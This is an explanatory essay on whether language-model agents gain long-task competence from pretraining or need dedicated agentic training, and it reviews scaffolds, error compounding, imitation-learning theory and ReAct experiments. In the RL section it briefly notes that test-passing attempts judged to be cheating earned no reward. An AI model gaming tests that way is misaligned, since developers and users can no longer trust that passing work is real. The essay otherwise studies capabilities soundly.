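# Whether long-horizon agentic competence emerges from scaling prediction or needs dedicated training

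## What the question asks and how language models become agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and reading what they return. Such agents now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Developers first trained the underlying models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Researchers disagree about how models trained this way become able to complete long tasks. Some expect the ability to emerge as models and their training text grow. Others think developers must train for it directly, on tasks where the model has to act. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) connects the answer to where developers should put their effort. If training a model on its own attempts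 adds new abilities, developers can extend what agents do by improving that training. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, agents are limited to the abilities the model gained from predicting text.

### One task, step by step

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,865 software tasks from 41 code repositories. One comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project to give every published book its own web page. Open Library's import tool, BookWorm, takes book data from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb, and gaps in those sources leave placeholder entries like "Book 978...". The task is to add Google Books as a fallback, which requires changing at least four files. BookWorm may query Google Books only for a 13-digit ISBN that Amazon cannot match, and only if the incoming request has two particular options switched on. If Google Books returns several matches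 for one ISBN, the program must log a warning and save nothing. A solution succeeds if it passes the tests that the old code failed and still passes those that the old code passed.

The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. A surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, does that for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs each tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. There may be hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a final message, which ends the loop.

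In a possible run on the Open Library task, the model searches the repository for "isbndb" to find where the existing sources plug in, and opens the matching files. It writes a function that fetches a record from Google Books, then runs the tests. One test crashes because the function can't process a book with no author listed. The model reads the error trace, handles the missing field, reruns the tests, and moves on to the batch-import script, which still queries Amazon directly. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training data for coding agents, describes the usual pattern as localize, read, edit, test and revise. In its notation, at step $t$ the model draws an action $a_t$ from a distribution that depends on the task $q$ and on the history $h_{t-1}$ of earlier actions and results, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including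 its outcome.

Every item in that record is text, so at each step the model continues a document, as it did in its earliest training, but part of the document now comes from a computer that responds to what the model writes. Because the task is so similar to that early training, it is worth considering whether prediction alone might be enough.

A run like this requires three abilities, which may have different origins. One is keeping to the goal. The condition about the two options is near the top of the prompt, and the model may read a lot of file contents and test output after it before editing the batch-import script. If the prompt is about to exceed the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which also has to preserve the goal. Deng and colleagues describe failed runs in which the model built an elaborate environment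 to reproduce a problem when the task was a simple code cleanup.

Another ability is recovering from errors, of which the missing author is a mild example. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early study of coding agents, reports that an edit attempted by GPT-4 Turbo had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of that drop occurs because hard edits are more likely to fail the first time. Still, repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unresolved tasks in one test set.

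The remaining ability is using tools in sequence, where each call depends on the result of the last. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director must find out who directed the film before it can search for that person's nationality, and repeating a single search will not help. Dependence between steps is also what makes a task long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running set of measurements that rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

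There is some evidence that a model can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another, since two models that were strong in 2025 failed in quite different ways. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort failed runs by cause. Among runs that ended without submitting a solution, tool errors accounted for 96% of GPT-5's failures but only 9% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Sonnet 4 mostly ran out of context (57%) or got stuck in a loop (34%). The labels are rough, with only one per run.

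### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and trains the model to give a high probability to the token that comes next. The company Reflection pretrained its open model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, a little over a third of them code, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model that has had only this training is a base model. Pretraining text largely lacks the work behind the results it contains. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining collections usually contain almost no agent interactions. They contain plenty of finished code changes, but as *daVinci-Dev* points out, a finished change shows which files a programmer altered. It doesn't show how the programmer found them or how failed tests shaped the next attempt.

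Like pretraining, mid-training teaches a model to predict the next token, but on a smaller body of text that developers pick with later uses in mind. The amount of text varies a lot. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 100 billion, while Singhal and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used up to 500 billion for mid-training. About 41% of their mixture was pull requests (proposed code changes, with the discussion around them), 20% was whole repositories and 10% was records of agents at work. Most of the rest was text reused from pretraining. According to NVIDIA's model report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the stages that follow, together called post-training, shape the model's behaviour.

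Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce chosen demonstrations token by token, and for agents these demonstrations are trajectories. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model, agent data made up 5.7% of the training targets in the first phase of SFT and 68.9% in the last. The developers kept mistaken steps in the trajectories as context but did not train on them, so that the model would learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

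Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for the outcome of its own attempts, regardless of the steps it took. For software, the outcome is usually a test result. Reflection built tasks from real changes in code repositories by restoring each repository to its state before the change. It kept a task only if the tests failed in that state and passed once the original fix was applied. Attempts that passed the tests earned no reward if another model judged that they had cheated. The whole run, which also covered mathematics, science and web search, included more than 100 million attempts.

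The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes what the model can do. *SWE-MILE* (2026) surveys designs ranging from special commands for searching and editing, through a bare command line, to a fixed pipeline that sets the order of work in advance. In the *SWE-agent* experiments, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of a test set with a plain command line and 18% with an interface designed for it, so a test score reflects both the model and its scaffold. One feature of that interface blocked edits that would break the code's syntax, and removing it lowered the score by three points. A scaffold can therefore do some of the work of recovering from mistakes. Codex also has a tool for keeping a written plan, which should help the model keep to its goal.

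A finished model has been through most or all of these stages, so it is hard to say where an ability came from. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* says Beam "organically" developed tool use in RL, but Beam had already gone through mid-training on software engineering and terminal use, and a round of SFT.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Agentic training is any training, by imitation or RL, on multi-step interaction with tools or an environment. Emergence is the hypothesis that enough training on prediction produces long-horizon competence by itself, so that a base model in a scaffold needs at most a prompt. Elicitation is the hypothesis that prediction builds the competence but leaves it hard to elicit, and that a little agentic training brings it out. Dedicated training is the hypothesis that models learn much of the competence only from agentic training.

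The hypotheses differ on four points that experiments can check. One of these points involves pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds.

| | Emergence | Elicitation | Dedicated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger base models | Finish longer tasks with only a prompt | May still do poorly with a prompt, but gain more from the same small dose of training | Improve at single steps; long tasks stay out of reach without agentic training |
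| Agentic training needed | None | Little, and gains soon level off | Much, and gains continue as it grows |
| pass@k before and after RL | Already high before; RL changes little | RL lifts pass@1; at large k the earlier model catches up | A gap remains at large k |
| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | As wide as the pretraining text | Wide, well beyond the training tasks | Strong near the training tasks, weaker further off |

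The meaning of the pass@k row depends on how many attempts the model gets. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of tasks it can solve at least once given unlimited attempts. They call it capability expansion when RL adds a task to this set, and efficiency improvement when RL raises the success rate on tasks already in it. Under a literal reading of this definition, expansion could almost never happen, because a language model sampled without restrictions gives every possible string some tiny probability and would eventually solve any task by luck. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, instead considers what a model can reach in a feasible number of attempts. Even then, RL has a very different starting point if the model finds a solution once in five attempts than if it finds one once in a hundred thousand.

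Qu also describes composition-limited tasks, which fall between elicitation and dedicated training. A model can do each part of such a task separately (finding the file, writing the edit, reading the error) but almost never combines the parts into a complete solution. Qu expects successful RL on these tasks to improve results at large k as well as at k = 1. In the table, that pattern counts as evidence for dedicated training, even though the model only learned to combine skills it already had. If the model lacks the component skills, Qu expects RL alone to struggle because it has too few successes to reward, and recommends teaching those skills through mid-training or SFT.

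Comparisons also depend on the starting model. The "base" model in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its makers had already tuned to follow instructions. The experiment can therefore show what RL adds after that tuning, but it cannot test whether agentic competence emerges from prediction. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) has a cleaner design, applying RL directly to pretraining checkpoints, but it covers mathematics rather than agentic tasks.

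Transfer to other tasks is the least useful evidence for telling the hypotheses apart. Agentic training could teach a model a general habit that it didn't learn from prediction, such as checking its work, and that habit could then help on many tasks. Lower scores on other tasks are a better sign that the model learned something narrow. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) reports that agentic post-training on its own lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on other coding and tool-use tests, in some cases by more than ten points.

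The answer may differ across the three abilities. Pretraining text is full of commands and code, so models may need only a little extra training to use tools. Records of people failing, noticing and backing out are scarcer, so recovery is more likely to need dedicated training. The answer may also vary by task. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL extended what a model could solve only on tasks that pretraining had covered thinly and that lay at the edge of the model's competence.

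### What counts as dedicated

"Dedicated" is an ambiguous word here, because mid-training on agent records is still next-token prediction. *TrajLong* (2026) gives the quantity that such training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is a token of the record, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it does not. If $m_t$ is 1 for every token, this is the ordinary pretraining loss. If $m_t$ is 0 for tool outputs, the model is trained to predict only the agent's own moves. Developers use both versions. *SWE-Universe* (2026) counted every token when mid-training on 500,000 successful trajectories, whereas Singhal and colleagues left tool outputs out of the loss.

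Even RL can take this form. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, consider a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the model's chance of solving task $x$, which is the sum of the probabilities $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of all successful attempts $y$. Differentiating the logarithm of that sum weights each successful attempt by its share of the total, which gives

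$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta^+}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta^+$ is the model's own distribution over attempts, restricted to those that succeed. RL of this kind is therefore also prediction, of text that the model itself wrote and that passed the test.

So we have to distinguish dedicated training from prediction by the data rather than the training objective. Training is dedicated if its data records action in an environment and developers chose the data for that reason. By this standard, mid-training on trajectories is agentic training, and its success is not evidence for emergence. Some data is hard to classify. Most of the *daVinci-Dev* collection, 68.6 billion tokens, consists of ordinary pull requests that the researchers rearranged so that the relevant files come before the edits, in the order an agent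 would encounter them. Only 3.1 billion tokens come from agents running real code.

Somebody also has to produce the trajectories. Singhal and colleagues took some of their mid-training records from earlier teacher models, and another developer's model, GLM-5.2, generated most of their SFT data. A student model can learn by prediction alone what its teacher may have needed RL to learn, so training an agent without RL does not show that RL was unnecessary for the models that generated its data.

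### Necessary or merely cheapest

Whether agentic training is necessary is a separate question from whether it is the cheapest way to build a capable agent. Developers now spend heavily on it, but this doesn't show that it is necessary, because they would do the same if prediction alone could produce the competence at ten times the cost. Necessity is harder to establish because it is a claim about base models larger than any that exist. The realistic evidence is the trend in how well prompted base models perform agentic tasks as they grow.

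Showing that one training method is more efficient than another requires comparing them at equal budgets, and few such comparisons exist. *daVinci-Dev* argues that mid-training on agent-like data scales better than relying on expensive RL alone. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their mid-training with spending the same tokens on longer pretraining or SFT. Their experiments can show that the stage helps, but not that it is the best use of the tokens, let alone that agents need it.

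The amount of RL developers use also doesn't show how much a model needs. Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then ran RL for four weeks on about 10,500 of the same type, so RL took at least 1.7 times as much GPU time as pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records scores that kept rising with more RL, without a plateau. This could still fit elicitation, even though elicitation should need only a small amount of RL. Part of the run went on mathematics and science, and rising scores can also mean that the model became more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Distinguishing new abilities from greater reliability would require measuring pass@k at large k before and after the run.

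## What theory says about learning long tasks from prediction

### Why predicting text might teach goal pursuit

The theoretical case for emergence starts from the fact that people usually write for a purpose, and a reader who can tell what it is will better guess what comes next. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model trained only to predict text sometimes forms approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these representations then shape what the model writes. The model infers the author's goal without being given labels for it, because doing so improves its predictions.

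Andreas tried the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article had a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles. Partway through articles the network had not seen, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas also describes an experiment in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that neuron's value.

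Both experiments concern a trait that stays fixed throughout a short document. A coding agent has to keep its goal even when crashes and unexpected files give it reason to change its plan. Andreas's general description of an agent includes a loop of acting, observing and revising beliefs, but in the accompanying account of how text is produced, an author simply forms an intention and writes it down.

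Finished text, such as a published proof or a completed code change, seldom shows the approaches that failed or how someone recovered from them. Some writing does, such as a forum thread in which someone debugs a program over several days, so records of recovery exist but are scarce.

### How small errors add up

A simple model shows what poor recovery costs. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of success is then $s = p^n$, so the number of steps the agent can complete at success rate $s$ is

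$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With a per-step success rate of $p = 0.99$, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, that length rises to about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. This supports emergence, because if larger models keep making fewer errors per step, they will finish longer tasks without learning anything specific to long tasks.

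By the same formula, the two agents can complete only 22 and 223 steps at an 80% success rate. The 80% length is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% length, or about a third, whatever the value of $p$.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to METR's measurements, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however much of the task it has done. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life. The model fitted METR's data about as well as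 METR's own curve, which has one more free parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

The assumption that one wrong step ruins the task fails if the agent can recover from errors. If each step is correct with probability $p$ and the agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage is $(1-p)(1-r)$, ignoring the time that repairs take. An agent with $p = 0.99$ that repairs nine errors in ten has a lasting error rate of 0.001, so it can go about 693 steps instead of 69 before its chance of success falls to 50%. Making a tenth as many errors, without repairing any, would have the same effect.

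The same calculation weakens Ord's inference about recovery. If the agent repairs the same fraction of its errors throughout, its success rate still falls exponentially with task length, only more slowly. So an agent can have a constant hazard even if it makes many errors and fixes most of them.

In 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$. Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, $\lambda$ sets the overall scale, and a $k$ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. These estimates might suggest that agents become less likely to fail once they are well into a task, and that the effect is stronger for people.

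*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a curve cannot support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent could have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Its hazard would be constant on every task, but lengthening tasks from zero to one hour would cut its average success rate by 33%, while lengthening them from four hours to five would cut it by only 20%, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

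Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long, even when difficulty varies. If the tasks that match are less than twice as long, that is evidence against a constant or falling hazard. Five frontier models in one release of METR's data showed this pattern, the reverse of what Hamilton's curves suggested. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one carried on for longer, which these data can't confirm. Zhao concludes that the question needs experiments on the same task at several lengths. Without them, the shape of these curves is poor evidence about whether agents recover.

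### How a learner drifts off its teacher's path

So far $p$ has been a fixed number, but an agent's accuracy depends on the situation, and its own mistakes can put it in situations its training never covered. Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying recorded expert demonstrations, worked on this problem long before language agents existed. Their results apply to pretrained language models because pretraining is formally a case of imitation learning, with writers as the experts and tokens as the actions.

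The classic result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. A learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, the learner's policy $\pi$ and the expert's policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

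One factor of $T$ arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and the other because it may then incur the full penalty on every remaining step. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra penalty can be as high as 10, even though a learner following the expert's path would have only about a 10% chance of making any mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some problems the penalty does grow with the square of the task's length.

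For example, a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. A learner that drifts slightly to one side sees a view it has little training on, so it steers worse and drifts further. Similarly, a coding agent that makes a bad edit has to continue from a half-broken repository of a kind that finished code changes don't contain.

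Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a learner to imitate an expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts on its own, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new learner on all of it, and repeats. The training data thus comes to include the situations that the learner's own mistakes create.

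If a learner has error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. This hundredfold difference depends on mistakes being reversible and on the error rate staying equally low in the messier states that the learner reaches by itself. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as it can after most code edits, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one wrong action spoils everything after it, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and then the advantage disappears.

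For language agents, this is the main theoretical argument for dedicated training, especially on the model's own attempts. RL trains on these attempts, but no expert provides the right action in each state, so the model has to find corrections by trial and error, and DAgger's guarantee does not apply. SFT can cover some of the missing states if the demonstrations include errors and their repair, as those for *Nanbeige4.2-3B* did, but the trained model may still make different errors.

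### When imitation copes with long tasks

For more than a decade, the squared term looked like a basic weakness of learning from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from how earlier researchers had measured the learner's error. They analysed imitation with log loss, the loss that pretraining also uses. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

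$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \leq 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is expected reward and $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. $R$ is the range of the total reward, $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose among, which measures the complexity of its model class. The formula doesn't include the length of the task.

The proof treats each trajectory as a whole. The log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the trajectory, so training fits the distribution of whole trajectories, not just the average step. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting, and the proof doesn't require multiplying a per-step error by the length of the task.

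This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's because they take the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues take the number of demonstrations as given. A demonstration of 1,000 steps contains ten times as many examples as one of 100 steps. If the same rule for choosing actions applies at every step, the learner's error per step can fall about tenfold, which cancels the effect of the extra length.

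The result depends on several conditions, and language agents meet some of them. The range of the total reward must not grow with the length of the task, which holds when a set of tests grades the finished work as pass or fail. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Learning is slower when the expert acts with some randomness, as people do, and the shortfall then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Even in that case, the bound does not depend on the length of the task.

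The required policy may become more complex as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking task and an Atari game at lengths from 50 to 500 steps, and the gap to the expert did not widen with length. The gap did widen when they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to complete sequences of nested brackets. They attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Walking is much the same at step 400 as at step 40, whereas closing brackets correctly requires keeping track of every bracket still open. Software work seems closer to the bracket task, since a late edit has to fit all the earlier ones.

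Another condition is that the model class contains the expert, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. No model can exactly reproduce everyone who writes on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the condition fails in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best model in the class has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the source of the text, next-token prediction can settle on a model whose squared distance is about $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the length of the sequence. They prove that every method that minimises a sum of per-token losses has this weakness in the worst case, including methods that collect new data as DAgger does. Some procedures avoid it in principle, but the one they analyse is impractical to compute. These results mean that nobody can rely on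 the 2024 guarantee for a model that only approximates its source, but because they are worst cases, they don't show that the errors of real language models grow this way.

For emergence, the most important condition of the guarantee is that the learner has seen complete demonstrations of the task, and pretraining text contains almost none. The guarantee applies much more naturally to mid-training or SFT on trajectories. Foster and colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt that long tasks require RL, but little reason to think that ordinary text is enough. The guarantee is also relative to the expert's performance, so it doesn't show that a learner can do tasks the expert can't.

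The same paper gives an example in which correcting mistakes is much easier to learn than avoiding them. In a two-step problem, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move can make up for a bad first one. A learner that has only recordings of the expert needs a large number of them to imitate the first move. A learner that can act and ask the expert for advice gives up on the first move and quickly learns the repair. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived. If real tasks are often like this, acting during training helps most with learning to recover from mistakes.

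### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

Even perfect prediction can produce a poor agent. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. The model predicts perfectly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly expects a prize.

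Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random and again expects a prize with certainty, because in all its training data the opened box held the prize. The correct probability is one half. The model has taken its own guess as a sign that somebody knew where the prize was. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box opened. The model uses $P(\theta \mid a)$, which is 1 when $\theta = a$. It ought to use

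$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $do(a)$ marks an action that the model chose without knowing $\theta$. Choosing a box tells the model nothing about where the prize was. Only opening it does. And if a frog jumps out, the model is in a situation that its records don't contain at all, just like the driver on the verge.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this problem in language models. A model is asked about a research paper whose author it can't identify, and it guesses "Maxwell". People who write an author's name usually know it, so once the name is in the text, the model continues as though Maxwell were the author. A coding agent could make the same mistake with a function name. Programmers seldom call functions that don't exist, so the model could take its own invented call as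 evidence that the function exists.

The problem does not arise when the record includes everything the expert relied on. In the example, if the records show where the prize is, the model learns to open that box. Language agents are somewhere in between, because the prompt and the repository hold much of what a programmer would use, but not what the programmer remembers from last year or heard from a colleague. Tools also help, because running the code produces an error message that the model did not write. An agent that checks its guesses early should therefore have less of this problem than one that writes for a long time without running anything.

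Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure that affects planning. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A model trained on players who choose at random is then asked for the first move of a winning player. It picks a heart two times in three, because most random players who start with a diamond pick a heart later and lose. The model itself would always pick diamonds after a first diamond. But its first move reflects how the random players would continue, so it tends to avoid a plan that needs several good moves in a row.

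According to Douglas and colleagues, a larger model trained on more of the same data would still have both problems, because it would only predict the same players more accurately. Training the model on its own play removes both problems. In the box example, the new records would include the frogs the model found when it guessed wrong, so opening a box would no longer be a sign of a prize. In the card game, repeatedly retraining the model on its own wins raises its chance of opening with a diamond from a third to a half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. This retraining is close to the form of RL that Song and colleagues described, in which a model learns to predict its own successful attempts.

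This is the theoretical argument against emergence that is hardest to answer with scale, because it applies even to a flawless predictor. Its strength depends on the pretraining text, which also includes examples of people who guess, admit that they are guessing and turn out to be wrong. A model could learn from them to treat guesses as uncertain. Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the two failures in small models playing simple games, so how much they limit a large language model remains an empirical question.

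### Would a prompt have shown it?

A different argument starts from what base models had failed to do. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) is an online forecast that existing methods would not lead to general AI. It led to a dispute about whether pretraining had taught models any agency at all. The case that it had not runs as follows:

1. Agency means staying on target over a long chain of inferences, even once the task has become very complex in terms of the patterns the model had memorised.
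2. If pretraining had taught models this, some simple prompt or scaffold would have brought out at least a trace of it. Telling models to think step by step improved their scores almost at once, well before developers trained models to reason at length.
3. Nothing similar had turned up for agency. No instruction to pursue a goal obsessively made agents better, and early scaffolds such as AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a GPT model in a loop, did not reveal it either.
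4. Judging by the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the ability should have appeared by GPT-4 if scale was going to produce it.

So base models had not learned agency, and making them larger would not change that. The reply in the discussion under the post rejects the second premise:

1. Step-by-step prompting never brought out the kind of reasoning that matters most, a search that tries possibilities, drops blind alleys and keeps making progress for up to 100,000 tokens.
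2. RL on problems with checkable answers did bring it out. After that, fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked examples was enough to bring it out convincingly.
3. A thousand examples are too few to teach such an ability from nothing, so pretraining must already have supplied most of it.
4. An ability can therefore be within reach of a little training several model generations before a prompt reveals it, and agency may be an ability of this kind.

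A base model's failure to finish long tasks is weak evidence that it lacks the skills, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish a 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, which anyone trying out prompts would call failure. If a little training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Partial progress should still be visible before that training if it is measured step by step.

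Some theory also supports the idea that pretraining prepares a model for later training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies coverage, which is roughly whether a model gives good answers enough probability for later training to find and strengthen them. It proves that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the prediction loss. A model may therefore become more trainable while its loss hardly changes. However, coverage depends on the training text. If that text rarely shows people recovering from errors, the model may give recovery too little probability for a small amount of later training to find and strengthen it.

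The weak point of the reply is its third premise. The worked examples existed only because RL had already produced models that reason this way, so they show how little training it takes to pass the ability on once some model has it, but not how much it takes to find it. Long reasoning also takes place entirely in text the model writes, whereas an agent has to cope with an environment it doesn't control. And without a limit on how much training counts as a little, a defender of the reply could explain away any failure.

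The post described language models as no better at agency than in the days of GPT-3.5, but later agents are better. That counts against the post's wider forecast, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because those agents had agentic training and both sides accept that such training can help. A better test would be to give base models of different sizes the same small set of demonstrations and check whether the larger ones gain more, as the elicitation view predicts.

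## What larger models can do before they are trained as agents

### Prompting a model to act

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test. They used Google's PaLM base models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Their method, also called ReAct, puts a few worked examples in the prompt. Each example records the thoughts a person wrote down while solving a similar task, the actions they took and the results. The model continues in the same form, and a scaffold carries out its actions.

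One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. A typical task is to examine a piece of paper under a desk lamp, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps. With two worked examples for each type of task, the largest PaLM model completed 71% of 134 new games using the best of six prompts, and 57% on average. When the model didn't write out thoughts, its best score was 45%, and it tended to lose track of the game or fail to break its goal into parts. Writing thoughts seems to help a base model keep to its goal. An older agent, trained to imitate 100,000 expert games of each type, completed 37%. That comparison makes prompting look stronger than it was, though, because other researchers had already fine-tuned the far smaller GPT-2 on 3,553 games and beaten the older agent by a wide margin.

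The model was weaker at recovering from errors. The researchers sorted by hand a sample of failed runs on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of these failures. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model then struggled to find a new approach.

The researchers also fine-tuned the two smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct records. With prompting alone, ReAct had been the worst of four methods at these sizes, but after fine-tuning it was the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompted version of the 540-billion model. A small amount of agentic training helped more than a roughly eightfold increase in size, which fits the view that such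 training elicits abilities the model already has. The researchers did not fine-tune the largest model, so they could not check whether the benefit keeps growing with size. The tasks were also short, and fewer than 1% of the correct runs used all seven permitted steps.

The ALFWorld result may depend heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success to how closely those examples resembled the test tasks, and reports that even using synonyms in the examples could disrupt performance. A model that needs a near-copy of the task in its prompt has learned to continue a pattern, and handling a new software project requires much more than that.

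AutoGPT and similar programs gave a model a goal in plain words, without examples to follow, and let it write and carry out its own list of subtasks. The model often repeated the same steps or drifted away from the goal. The models had already been tuned to follow instructions, so these failures show the limits of prompts and scaffolds at the time more than the limits of pretraining.

### Following a known plan for many steps

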